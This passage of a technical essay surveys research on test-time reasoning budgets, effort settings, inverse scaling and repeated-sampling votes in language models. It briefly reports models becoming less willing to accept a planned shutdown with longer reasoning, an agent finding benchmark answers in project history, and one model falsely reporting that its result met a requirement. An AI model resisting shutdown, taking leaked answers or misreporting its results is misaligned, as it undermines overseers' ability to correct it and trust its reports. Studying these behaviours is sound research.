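The slope can also miss a bias, because the score leaves out the constant β₀. A model that raised every estimate by five points would score zero, even though its revisions would be entirely predictable. A positive slope also does not show which of the two estimates is wrong. If a model's first estimates are too cautious, so that events it puts at 60% happen 80% of the time, moving from 60% to 80% is an improvement, but the score counts it as entrenchment.

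He and colleagues did not systematically test models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which are now the usual kind. They included one, DeepSeek-R1, whose scores were positive in all nine chain-of-thought settings but averaged about 0.05, below the overall average of 0.075.

The biochemical study tested five newer models with reasoning on. Each model proposed experiments in chemistry or biology, saw the results, and proposed more. After a correction for random errors, every model had a negative slope, meaning it reacted too strongly to new results instead of holding on to its first views. The difference from He and colleagues' findings may come from the tasks. Models in the biochemical study received new data in every round, while He and colleagues mainly measured what happens when a model keeps reasoning without new data.

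### Telling a sound first judgement from an entrenched one

A model may answer "two months" with probability 0.99 at every effort setting because it read the lease's notice clause correctly, or because it started by confusing the landlord's two-month notice period with the tenant's one-month period. Its reasoning would look equally careful in both cases.

The two cases can respond differently if the model starts with an argument for another answer and has to check it against the lease. A model whose answer rests on the correct clause should reject the argument and return to "two", while a model that made the mix-up may find its mistake. If the final answer follows whichever argument came first, the stability of the original estimate did not show that the evidence supported it.

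Cox and colleagues did something similar by making small edits to the models' correct reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes could predict almost every answer in advance, the models changed 52% to 78% of their correct answers after these edits, although they had kept their first answers when they wrote the reasoning themselves.

When the outcomes of many questions are known, one can compare the first and last estimates with what happened. If the slope is positive and the Brier score improves with reasoning, the first estimates were probably too cautious. If the score gets worse instead, the model is becoming more certain without good reason. Longer reasoning is then likely to add to the error, and a fresh run on the same prompt may not help either, because it starts from the same parameters and evidence.

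## Returns to longer reasoning, where they fall off and where they continue

Researchers measure the effect of a larger token budget by running the same model on the same questions at many budgets and plotting accuracy against tokens used. Accuracy usually rises steeply at first and then levels off. On a few tasks it later falls, and on others it is still rising after millions of tokens.

### What a logarithmic axis hides

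Charts of test-time compute usually put tokens on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the number of tokens by the same factor. With t for the number of tokens, the roughly straight line on OpenAI's chart for o1 has the equation

$$A(t)=a+b\,\log_{10}t$$

where b is the gain in percentage points from each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose b is 10 and a model gets 50% of its answers right with 1,000 tokens.

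| Tokens | Accuracy | Extra tokens for the last 10 points | Gain per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | | |
| 10,000 | 60% | 9,000 | 1.1 points |
| 100,000 | 70% | 90,000 | 0.11 points |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 900,000 | 0.011 points |

The four rows would be evenly spaced on the chart, but each step takes ten times as many extra tokens as the one before. *The Scaling Paradox*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, points out that the straight line for o1 therefore shows severe diminishing returns. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* attributes some of the excitement about o1 and o3 to people misreading such charts.

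Despite diminishing returns, as long as the line on the chart stays straight, ten times the tokens will add another 10 points, which may be worth the money if a solved problem is valuable enough. Where the line is flat, even a tenfold increase adds nothing.

A simple example shows how accuracy can rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the token count. Suppose that each problem has a minimum number of reasoning tokens, and that the model fails below it and succeeds above it. If the minimums are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 100,000 tokens, a third of the problems need between 100 and 1,000 tokens, a third need between 1,000 and 10,000, and a third need between 10,000 and 100,000. Accuracy then rises by 33 points for each tenfold increase in tokens and stops rising at 100,000, because the benchmark has no harder problems left. Even while overall accuracy is rising,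 more tokens add nothing on problems that the model has already solved.

An Alignment Forum post, *distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, separates the compute that a larger task needs from extra compute on the same task. It predicts that a model's costs will at first grow in proportion to the length of the task, as they would for a person paid by the hour. Near the limit of the model's ability, each further gain should take more compute than the last.

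Two early papers argued for using more test-time compute. In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* that giving easy questions little compute and hard ones a lot could beat using a larger model. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues controlled the length of reasoning with budget forcing, which adds the word "Wait" when the model tries to finish early and cuts the reasoning off at the budget. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones used in these papers.

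### Where the gains run out

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used budget forcing to measure accuracy at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They tested two open models, R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Each gain in the table is the rise in accuracy since the previous row, divided by the number of 500-token steps between the two rows.

| Budget | R1-32B accuracy | Gain per 500 tokens | s1-32B accuracy | Gain per 500 tokens |
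|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | | 24.8% | |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | +3.2 | 33.2% | +2.8 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | +2.2 | 41.8% | +2.2 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | +0.9 | 44.5% | +0.7 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | +0.9 | 47.1% | +0.7 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | +0.3 | 47.6% | +0.1 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | −0.1 | 45.8% | −0.2 |

The flattening agrees with other studies, but the downturn at the end is doubtful. R1-32B's drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems amounts to about half a problem. With one answer per problem, accuracy should move in steps of 1.67 points, but most of these figures don't fit those steps. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, R1-32B peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

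Zhou and colleagues also counted flips, meaning changes in a model's answer from one budget to the next. They report that on AIME, flips from right to wrong began to outnumber flips from wrong to right at about 7,000 tokens. This cannot be correct if their accuracy figures are, because R1-32B's accuracy kept rising until 12,000 tokens, and accuracy rises only when more answers flip from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Their reading of 80 flips from right to wrong is more useful. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried a second method and made a mistake, and in 10, the text had become repetitive.

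The best budget was also larger for harder problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded by level, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest, as the model with a minimum for each problem would predict. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports saturation on MATH-500 at a much lower 256 tokens. The results may differ because one study forced the model to continue up to the budget and the other mainly capped it.

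### Saturation by benchmark

Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, ran 19 open models on five benchmarks and estimated the number of arithmetic operations per question. Accuracy levelled off below 10¹⁶ operations on GSM8K and MATH-500, and at much higher counts on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond.

Those curves join up different models, so a point further to the right may come from a larger model and not from longer reasoning. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, ran at three effort settings, which allows a cleaner comparison:

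| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH-500 | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

Raising effort from medium to high added 23 points on AIME, 2 on GPQA and none on the two easier sets. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but a 23-point gain still means seven more solved.

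Nearly all of the models that Prucs and colleagues tested also used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, but this may only reflect the difficulty of the problems. Agarwal and colleagues compared long and short chains on the same problems. On easy problems, short chains did better for all eight models. On hard problems, the result depended on the model. Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long chains and 22% of its short ones, while DeepSeek-R1 was right in 48% of its long chains and 61% of its short ones. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement-learning method used in training determines how long a model can reason coherently.

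### Effort settings in newer models

The same pattern appears in models from 2026. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at each of their effort settings, with ten attempts per AIME 2026 problem and four per GPQA question.

| Model | Benchmark | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AIME 2026 | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
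| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | AIME 2026 | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPQA Diamond | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | AIME 2026 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | GPQA Diamond | 81.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

Most of the gain for the two GPT-5.6 models came from switching reasoning on. Above low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had only about three points left to gain on AIME and about two on GPQA, whereas the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna gained 21 and 8. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse at low effort than with reasoning off, perhaps because a model with reasoning off can still write its working in the answer.

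Higher effort settings also cost more on tasks that need no extra reasoning. On coding tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues also found reversals. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra high, gaining five tasks and losing eight. But a model can also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next at the same setting. When Sun, Kwon and colleagues analysed four runs per setting on another benchmark, reversals were about as common as chance would produce. Tasks that a model solved at low effort and failed at high effort are therefore evidence of overthinking only if there are more of them than two runs at the same effort would give. Zhou and colleagues had turned off random sampling, so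 this objection does not apply to their flips.

In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), high effort changed GPT-5.6 Terra's score by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7) on tasks that involve organising scattered information. The changes on individual tasks were no larger than the differences between identical runs. High effort used only 12% more tokens, however, so the test gives little evidence of what a much larger budget would do.

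### Tasks on which longer reasoning did worse

Accuracy that falls as reasoning gets longer is a stronger result than accuracy that levels off. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to produce such a decline and tested nine reasoning models on them. In a controlled setup, they asked the models for different amounts of reasoning. In a natural setup, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning length, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

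The natural setup is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes harm, because a contradiction or a confused line of reasoning can cause both a long chain and a wrong answer. Only the controlled setup varies the reasoning budget and measures the effect.

In a typical counting task with distractors, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew in the controlled setup. When irrelevant Python code replaced the probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80%. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural setup. OpenAI's o3 stayed stable on the probability version in the controlled setup and improved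 with longer reasoning on the code version.

In the traces that Gema and colleagues read, the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. They often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors. The question required no calculation, so the extra tokens could only go to irrelevant material.

A related test worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles. One prompt includes the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question is how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 recognised the birthday paradox, applied its mathematics, and did worse with longer reasoning. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most for o3, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

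The task most relevant to priors is grade prediction. The prompt lists facts about a student, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level, and the model predicts a grade between 0 and 10. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, the highest of any feature. With no reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended mainly on study hours, which is a sensible prior. With larger reasoning budgets, they depended more on sleep and stress, and the errors grew.

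Nothing in the prompt supported that change. A model can write plausible arguments for the importance of sleep and of stress, but neither argument is an observation about these students. If the model treats each one as evidence, it moves away from a good prior for no reason, like a reader who counts the same lease clause several times.

The effect varied by model and setup. In the controlled setup, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini got clearly worse, while Qwen3-32B improved and several others showed no clear trend. In the natural setup, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse. Adding 8 or 16 examples of real students and their grades reduced every model's errors and removed the decline for nearly all of them. The examples gave the models evidence about which features matter, so they no longer had to rely on arguments.

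The third task used 200 logic puzzles in which clues fix the position and properties of several people. In the natural setup, longer chains were less accurate for almost every model and contained more guesses and second-guessing. In the controlled setup, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again as its budget grew, and o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error. A larger budget therefore did not clearly harm the models, which makes sense for a task that requires many steps.

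Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they minded a planned shutdown, a question with no correct answer to work out. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted the shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and DeepSeek-R1's hardly changed.

Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that longer reasoning can make answers worse, but not how often this happens in normal use.

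### Budgets of millions of tokens

The strongest evidence that returns continue comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. These budgets count both what the model reads and what it writes, and are hundreds or thousands of times as large as the largest budget in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

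Six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 were tested on five benchmarks. The models could run code on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test practical software work, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, or on HealthBench, which grades replies to medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. Two further benchmarks tested cyberattack skills in an overlapping set of ten models.

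When an attempt grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the system replaced the earlier text with a summary the model had written. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it learned only that the system had saved its answer, and in the other it learned whether the answer was correct. An attempt ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer at least three times in a row.

The table compares the highest budget evaluators commonly use with the one McFadyen and colleagues used. Its fourth column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget between the two.

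| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain per tenfold increase | Total gain | Still rising at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points | Mostly newer models |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | about 9 points | 1.3 points | All six models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | about 6 points | 11.9 points | A few models |
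| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | about 1 point | 0.3 points | Some models |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | about 0.1 points | 0.3 points | None |

The total gain from a larger budget can mislead. Terminal-Bench scores rose by 1.3 points, but the budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench scores rose by 0.3 points with 625 times the usual budget, and every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

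The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, since the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. The cyber benchmarks give firmer support. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on 71 tasks that involve breaking into a system to find hidden text. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) after completing few of the steps and the newest (Claude Mythos Preview) after completing most of them.

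Models have only recently been able to use such budgets. AISI reported in March 2026 that extra budget had rarely helped on cyber tasks until November 2025, because models lost track of what they had done and did not recover from failures. Later models could use 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens productively. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while their gains in token efficiency were less consistent. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that a low cap also changes how fast AI appears to be improving.

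### What feedback and resubmission added

Submitting more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The best later result beat the first submission by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 14.2 on HealthBench, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench and 6.4 on FrontierMath.

Those gains depend on how McFadyen and colleagues scored the attempts. They counted an attempt as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When models got no feedback, scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good reply and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro there was no drop, because the models kept their correct answers. A user who can't check the submissions would get less than the reported gains.

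Telling the model whether it was right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on eventual success.

Feedback gives the model outside information, because each "incorrect" rules out one answer. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday could find it this way in at most 365 tries. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models typically made many short attempts and needed about 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain. Some of the rise with feedback therefore comes from elimination rather than better reasoning. The 9.3 points gained without feedback cannot come from elimination, though they still include the benefit of counting a question as correct if any submission is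 right.

Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept repeating its answer. On Terminal-Bench, about a third ran out of tokens. The HealthBench curve is flat up to a budget of 10 million tokens, but models settled on a reply early and rarely used the full budget.

### Why the task determines the return

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the model may have to write down the intermediate results, so the number of steps sets a minimum length for its reasoning. Gema and colleagues estimate that a five-by-five logic grid puzzle takes 25 deductions of about 100 tokens each, or 2,500 tokens, and an eight-by-eight puzzle takes 6,400. A model with fewer tokens than it needs has to skip steps or guess. Additional tokens let it check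 its work and go back after a mistake, but they help less than the tokens needed for the deductions.

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compares seven benchmarks by dividing the accuracy gained from reasoning by the factor by which token use increased, so a gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1. The 2025 AIME had the highest average score. MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests recall of academic knowledge, scored low even though its questions are hard. Wani and colleagues conclude that a task's structure predicts the return better than its difficulty does.

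In their figures for GPT-5.2, moving from medium to extra-high effort gained 2.3 points on AIME for a little over twice the tokens, and 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro for about six times the tokens. The same change lost 0.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, so extra tokens don't guarantee a gain on multi-step problems once the model has enough to complete the steps. Gains also differ between benchmarks partly because a model that already does well without reasoning has less left to gain.

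Two tasks that both involve step-by-step reasoning can respond differently to longer reasoning. *PetriBench* (2026) tests whether models can follow systems whose state changes at each step. More effort consistently raised overall accuracy, with smaller gains at higher budgets. On two tasks, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy overall, but longer individual answers tended to be the correct ones only on the task that asks for the minimum number of steps.

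Tools increase the return in another way, by letting the model observe something new. An agent that runs a program and reads an error message has evidence that was not in its prompt. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where agents have to search for the right tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 3.40 tasks out of five at its lowest effort and all five at its highest. In a harder version, the average rose from 1.25 to 4.90. The number of tokens it wrote per solved task hardly changed, so the number of solved tasks grew roughly in proportion to the tokens.

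An agent's search may turn up the answer itself. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks came with a project history that contained the real fix. Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked at the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at extra high effort. Its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3% between those settings. After they removed the history and blocked access to most of the internet, the success rate was 59.1% at both settings. They used only 44 tasks, but the result suggests that much of the apparent gain from reasoning came from looking things up.

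Extra compute is also more useful when the model can check its answer, provided the check is sound. An agent can learn from a failed unit test that its code is wrong, and often where to look, so it can keep trying until the test passes. But a check the model devises itself can contain the same mistake as its answer. In one Terminal-Bench task about DNA, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but it failed the official test. The same model had passed at low effort. Across the coding tasks, all eight models checked their work more at high effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed.

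Recall and judgement on fixed evidence offer none of these opportunities. A model that reads a medical conversation has all the evidence it will get, and it can state the relevant considerations in a few hundred tokens. HealthBench's flat curve fits this account. McFadyen and colleagues add that the flat curve could reflect the grader or their setup, and that using the compute differently might do better.

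Longer reasoning can help even with recall. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compared the references that GPT-5.5 gave for 1,000 papers at low and high effort. More of the references were verifiable at high effort. Some of the improvement may come from the model choosing better-known publications, which are easier to find. If so, the extra reasoning helped the model choose among references it already knew.

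The returns to longer reasoning can differ between questions about the same lease, even when its notice clause settles one of them at once. If the tenant asks for the last day they can give notice and still leave by 30 September, the answer may depend on the notice period, the day the rent falls due and the days allowed for delivery. The model has to work through these in order, so a few hundred reasoning tokens could prevent a mistake. If the tenant asks whether the landlord would agree to a shorter notice period, the lease contains almost no information about that, and emailing the landlord would help more than any amount of reasoning.

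## What repeated sampling can and cannot improve

Repeated sampling is the other way to use more compute, and its benefit depends on how the user combines the answers. Averaging the probabilities or returning the most common answer removes the differences between runs but not the errors they share, so both methods usually stop helping after a few dozen samples. Searching the samples for one correct answer can keep helping for thousands of samples, but only if there is a way to recognise it.

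### Averaging probabilities

Suppose that the evidence supports a probability of 60% for some event. A model's estimates average 70% over many runs and have a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run. The 10-point gap is the bias, b, and the 5 points are the spread, σ. The expected squared distance between the average of n runs and the supported probability is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

| Runs averaged | Squared bias | Remaining variance | Expected squared error |
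|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00025 | 0.01025 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.010025 |

Each estimate is the supported probability plus the bias plus a random error. The random errors are independent, so they partly cancel and the variance of the average shrinks as 1/n. The bias, which includes the effect of anything the runs share, such as a gap in the training data or a misleading article in the prompt, is the same in every run, so averaging does not reduce it. A single run with a bias of 5 points would have an expected squared error of 0.005, about half that of the average of a hundred runs with a bias of 10 points.

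If the event happens 60% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.24 plus the figure in the last column. That gives 0.2525 for one run and 0.25025 for ten, and adding more runs cannot bring it below 0.25.

The gain from averaging n runs is σ²(1 − 1/n), where σ is the spread between runs. It doesn't depend on the outcome, so a user can estimate it in advance from a handful of runs. The gain stays below 0.0025 when the spread is 5 points and below 0.04 when it is 20 points. Forecasting agents that search the web can have a large spread, because each run may find different articles. When a clause in the prompt settles the answer, every run gives nearly the same number, so averaging gains almost nothing.

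The samples do not reveal the bias. A hundred estimates centred on 70% look the same whether the evidence supports 70% or 60%.

### The answer that a vote converges to

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. A plurality vote therefore converges to the model's most common answer, right or wrong. For example, if a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and many different answers the remaining 25% of the time, the vote converges to the wrong answer.

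| Samples | Chance that the vote is right | Chance that at least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 43% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 28% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | nearly 100% |

The vote improves at first because ten samples are enough to outvote the scattered answers, but too few to reliably separate the wrong answer's 40% share from the right answer's 35%. After that, each extra sample makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If the shares were swapped, the vote would be right 57% of the time with 10 samples, 72% with 100 and 97% with 1,000.

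Most votes settle quickly. When a model gives the leading answer 70% of the time and the runner-up 20%, about ten samples are enough for the vote to settle. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls plurality voting a "mode amplifier" because the chance that the vote departs from the most common answer shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. If that answer is wrong, the chance that the vote picks the right one shrinks just as fast.

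Over a whole benchmark, the accuracy of the vote converges to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts* and compare it with coverage, the share of problems on which at least one sample is correct. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they used 10,000 samples per problem that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) collected for *Large Language Monkeys*. For MATH-500, they used 256 per problem from another public release.

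| Model | Benchmark | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, voting achieved nearly all of its gain by about 64 samples. The 256 answers to a typical problem were about as varied as 13 equally common answers, so the leading answer emerged early. The right answer appeared in more than half of the samples for only 20% of the problems. Voting still reached 45% accuracy because wrong answers often differ from one another, which lets the right answer win with less than half of the votes.

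These are small models from 2024, and none was trained in long reasoning. The contrast is similar for o1, a stronger model, where a 64-sample vote added nine points on AIME and less than one on GPQA Diamond. One likely reason is that GPQA has only four options per question, so wrong answers can be spread across only three of them.

Better ways of combining votes bring modest gains. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 samples for each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and divided them into 16 groups. A group whose samples disagreed passed more of its vote to groups with similar written reasoning. This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. A perfect judge choosing among the 16 groups' answers would have reached only 44.7%.

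### Votes that make most questions worse

Voting over repeated samples can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and compared the vote with a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

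Both can be true because voting causes many small losses and a few large gains. If 20% of the samples give the right answer and 50% give the same wrong one, a single sample is right 20% of the time and the vote is almost never right, so voting loses about 20 points. If the right answer is the most common, with 40% of the samples, voting can gain up to 60 points. A loss is always less than 50 points, because an answer that is not the most common has less than half of the samples. The largest losses Bahuguna observed were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

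Someone who cannot tell the two kinds of question apart does slightly better by voting. Telling them apart is difficult, because agreement among the samples was a poor guide to whether the vote was right:

| Share of samples giving the top answer | Qwen2.5-7B, top answer correct | Llama-3-8B, top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

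Agreement above 75% was a weak sign of a correct answer for Qwen and no sign of one for Llama. A rule that stops a vote early once the samples agree would therefore often stop on a wrong answer. Qwen is the better test because Llama's single-sample accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Token probabilities did not help either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, it typically favored its own letter over the next-best one by at least 780 million to one. As in the earlier example of chains that split 70 to 30, each finished chain put nearly all the probability on its own conclusion. Across different questions, Qwen's correct samples had slightly higher token probabilities than its incorrect ones. But Bahuguna found no such difference between correct and incorrect samples on the same question, which is the comparison a weighted vote would need.

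### Why the samples agree on a wrong answer

Independent samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer, so such agreement does not by itself show that the samples influence each other. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time, about 40 of 50 separate runs will agree on it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement independent sampling accounts for. For each question on which a batch of samples settled on a wrong answer, they used the other batches on that question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated independent samples at those rates and compared the simulated agreement with the observed agreement.

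The simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement in five open-weight models. For the GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, and 59–78% on AIME, where answers are whole numbers.

The unexplained agreement on AIME probably comes from how the data were collected. The GPT-4.1 samples came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferences could differ between batches. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues simulated this variation, they got more agreement than they had observed. The open-weight models all received the same prompt format, and their samples showed no unexplained agreement.

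If samples agree because the model has a fixed preference, drawing more of them only measures that preference more precisely. The preference may come from training data, the wording of the question, or a real but misleading clue, and repeated sampling cannot identify which.

### What two runs reveal

Two models with the same accuracy can gain very different amounts from voting. Suppose both average 80% on a set of yes-or-no questions. The first answers the same 80% of the questions correctly every time and always gets the rest wrong. The second has an 80% chance of being right on every question, on each attempt.

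| Model | One run | How often two runs disagree | Vote of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right or always wrong on a given question | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Right 80% of the time on every question | 80% | 32% | 89.6% |

One run per question cannot distinguish these models, but two can. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, works out how much two runs per question reveal about larger votes. Let μ be the accuracy of a single run and ν the share of questions on which both runs are right. The accuracy of a three-run vote, V, then lies between two bounds:

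$$\nu+\frac{2(\mu-\nu)^2}{1-\mu}\ \le\ V\ \le\ 3\nu-\frac{2\nu^2}{\mu}$$

If a model is right 80% of the time and exactly one of two runs is right on 16% of questions, both runs are right on 72% and both are wrong on 12%. A majority vote of three runs will be right on between 78.4% and 86.4% of questions, so it could be slightly worse than a single run. Liu shows that a gain is certain only when pairs of runs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones, and 16% is less than twice 12%.

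A simpler bound is that a majority vote of three runs changes accuracy by at most half the rate at which two runs disagree. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q, the vote changes that probability by q(1 − q)(2q − 1), which is at most q(1 − q) in size. Two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), twice that limit. For any number of votes, the change is at most the full disagreement rate. On a yes-or-no question, two runs disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so a user can measure this limit without knowing the answers.

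Liu tested the bounds on two tasks: judging whether two questions are duplicates, and judging whether a sentence answers a question. On the second task, Qwen2.5-7B's repeated answers differed on only about 0.6% of examples at a low temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random. After allowing for sampling error, three votes could add at most 0.46 points and five at most 0.47.

A vote of three helped more in two other settings. Based on two runs in each, the estimated gains were at least 0.70 and 0.72 points, at 95% confidence. With the third runs included, the measured gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points.

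With voting, a model sampled more randomly can also overtake one that is more accurate on a single run. Phi-4-mini at a high temperature was 0.86 points behind Llama 3.1-8B at a low temperature with one run, but 1.04 points ahead with a vote of five. On the duplicate-question task, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 lowered its single-run accuracy but increased the gain from a vote of five from −0.06 to 2.57 points. Some of the gain from voting therefore only recovers accuracy lost to the added randomness.

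Liu's bounds cover yes-or-no decisions and assume independent runs. With many possible answers, the correct answer can win a vote with fewer than half of the samples, so voting can do better than the upper bound.

### Coverage and the search for one correct answer

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero, so coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, keeps rising with more samples. Brown and colleagues sampled Llama-3-8B on 128 competition problems and found that coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried three ways of choosing a single answer: a plurality vote, a model trained to score answers, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went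 from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy.

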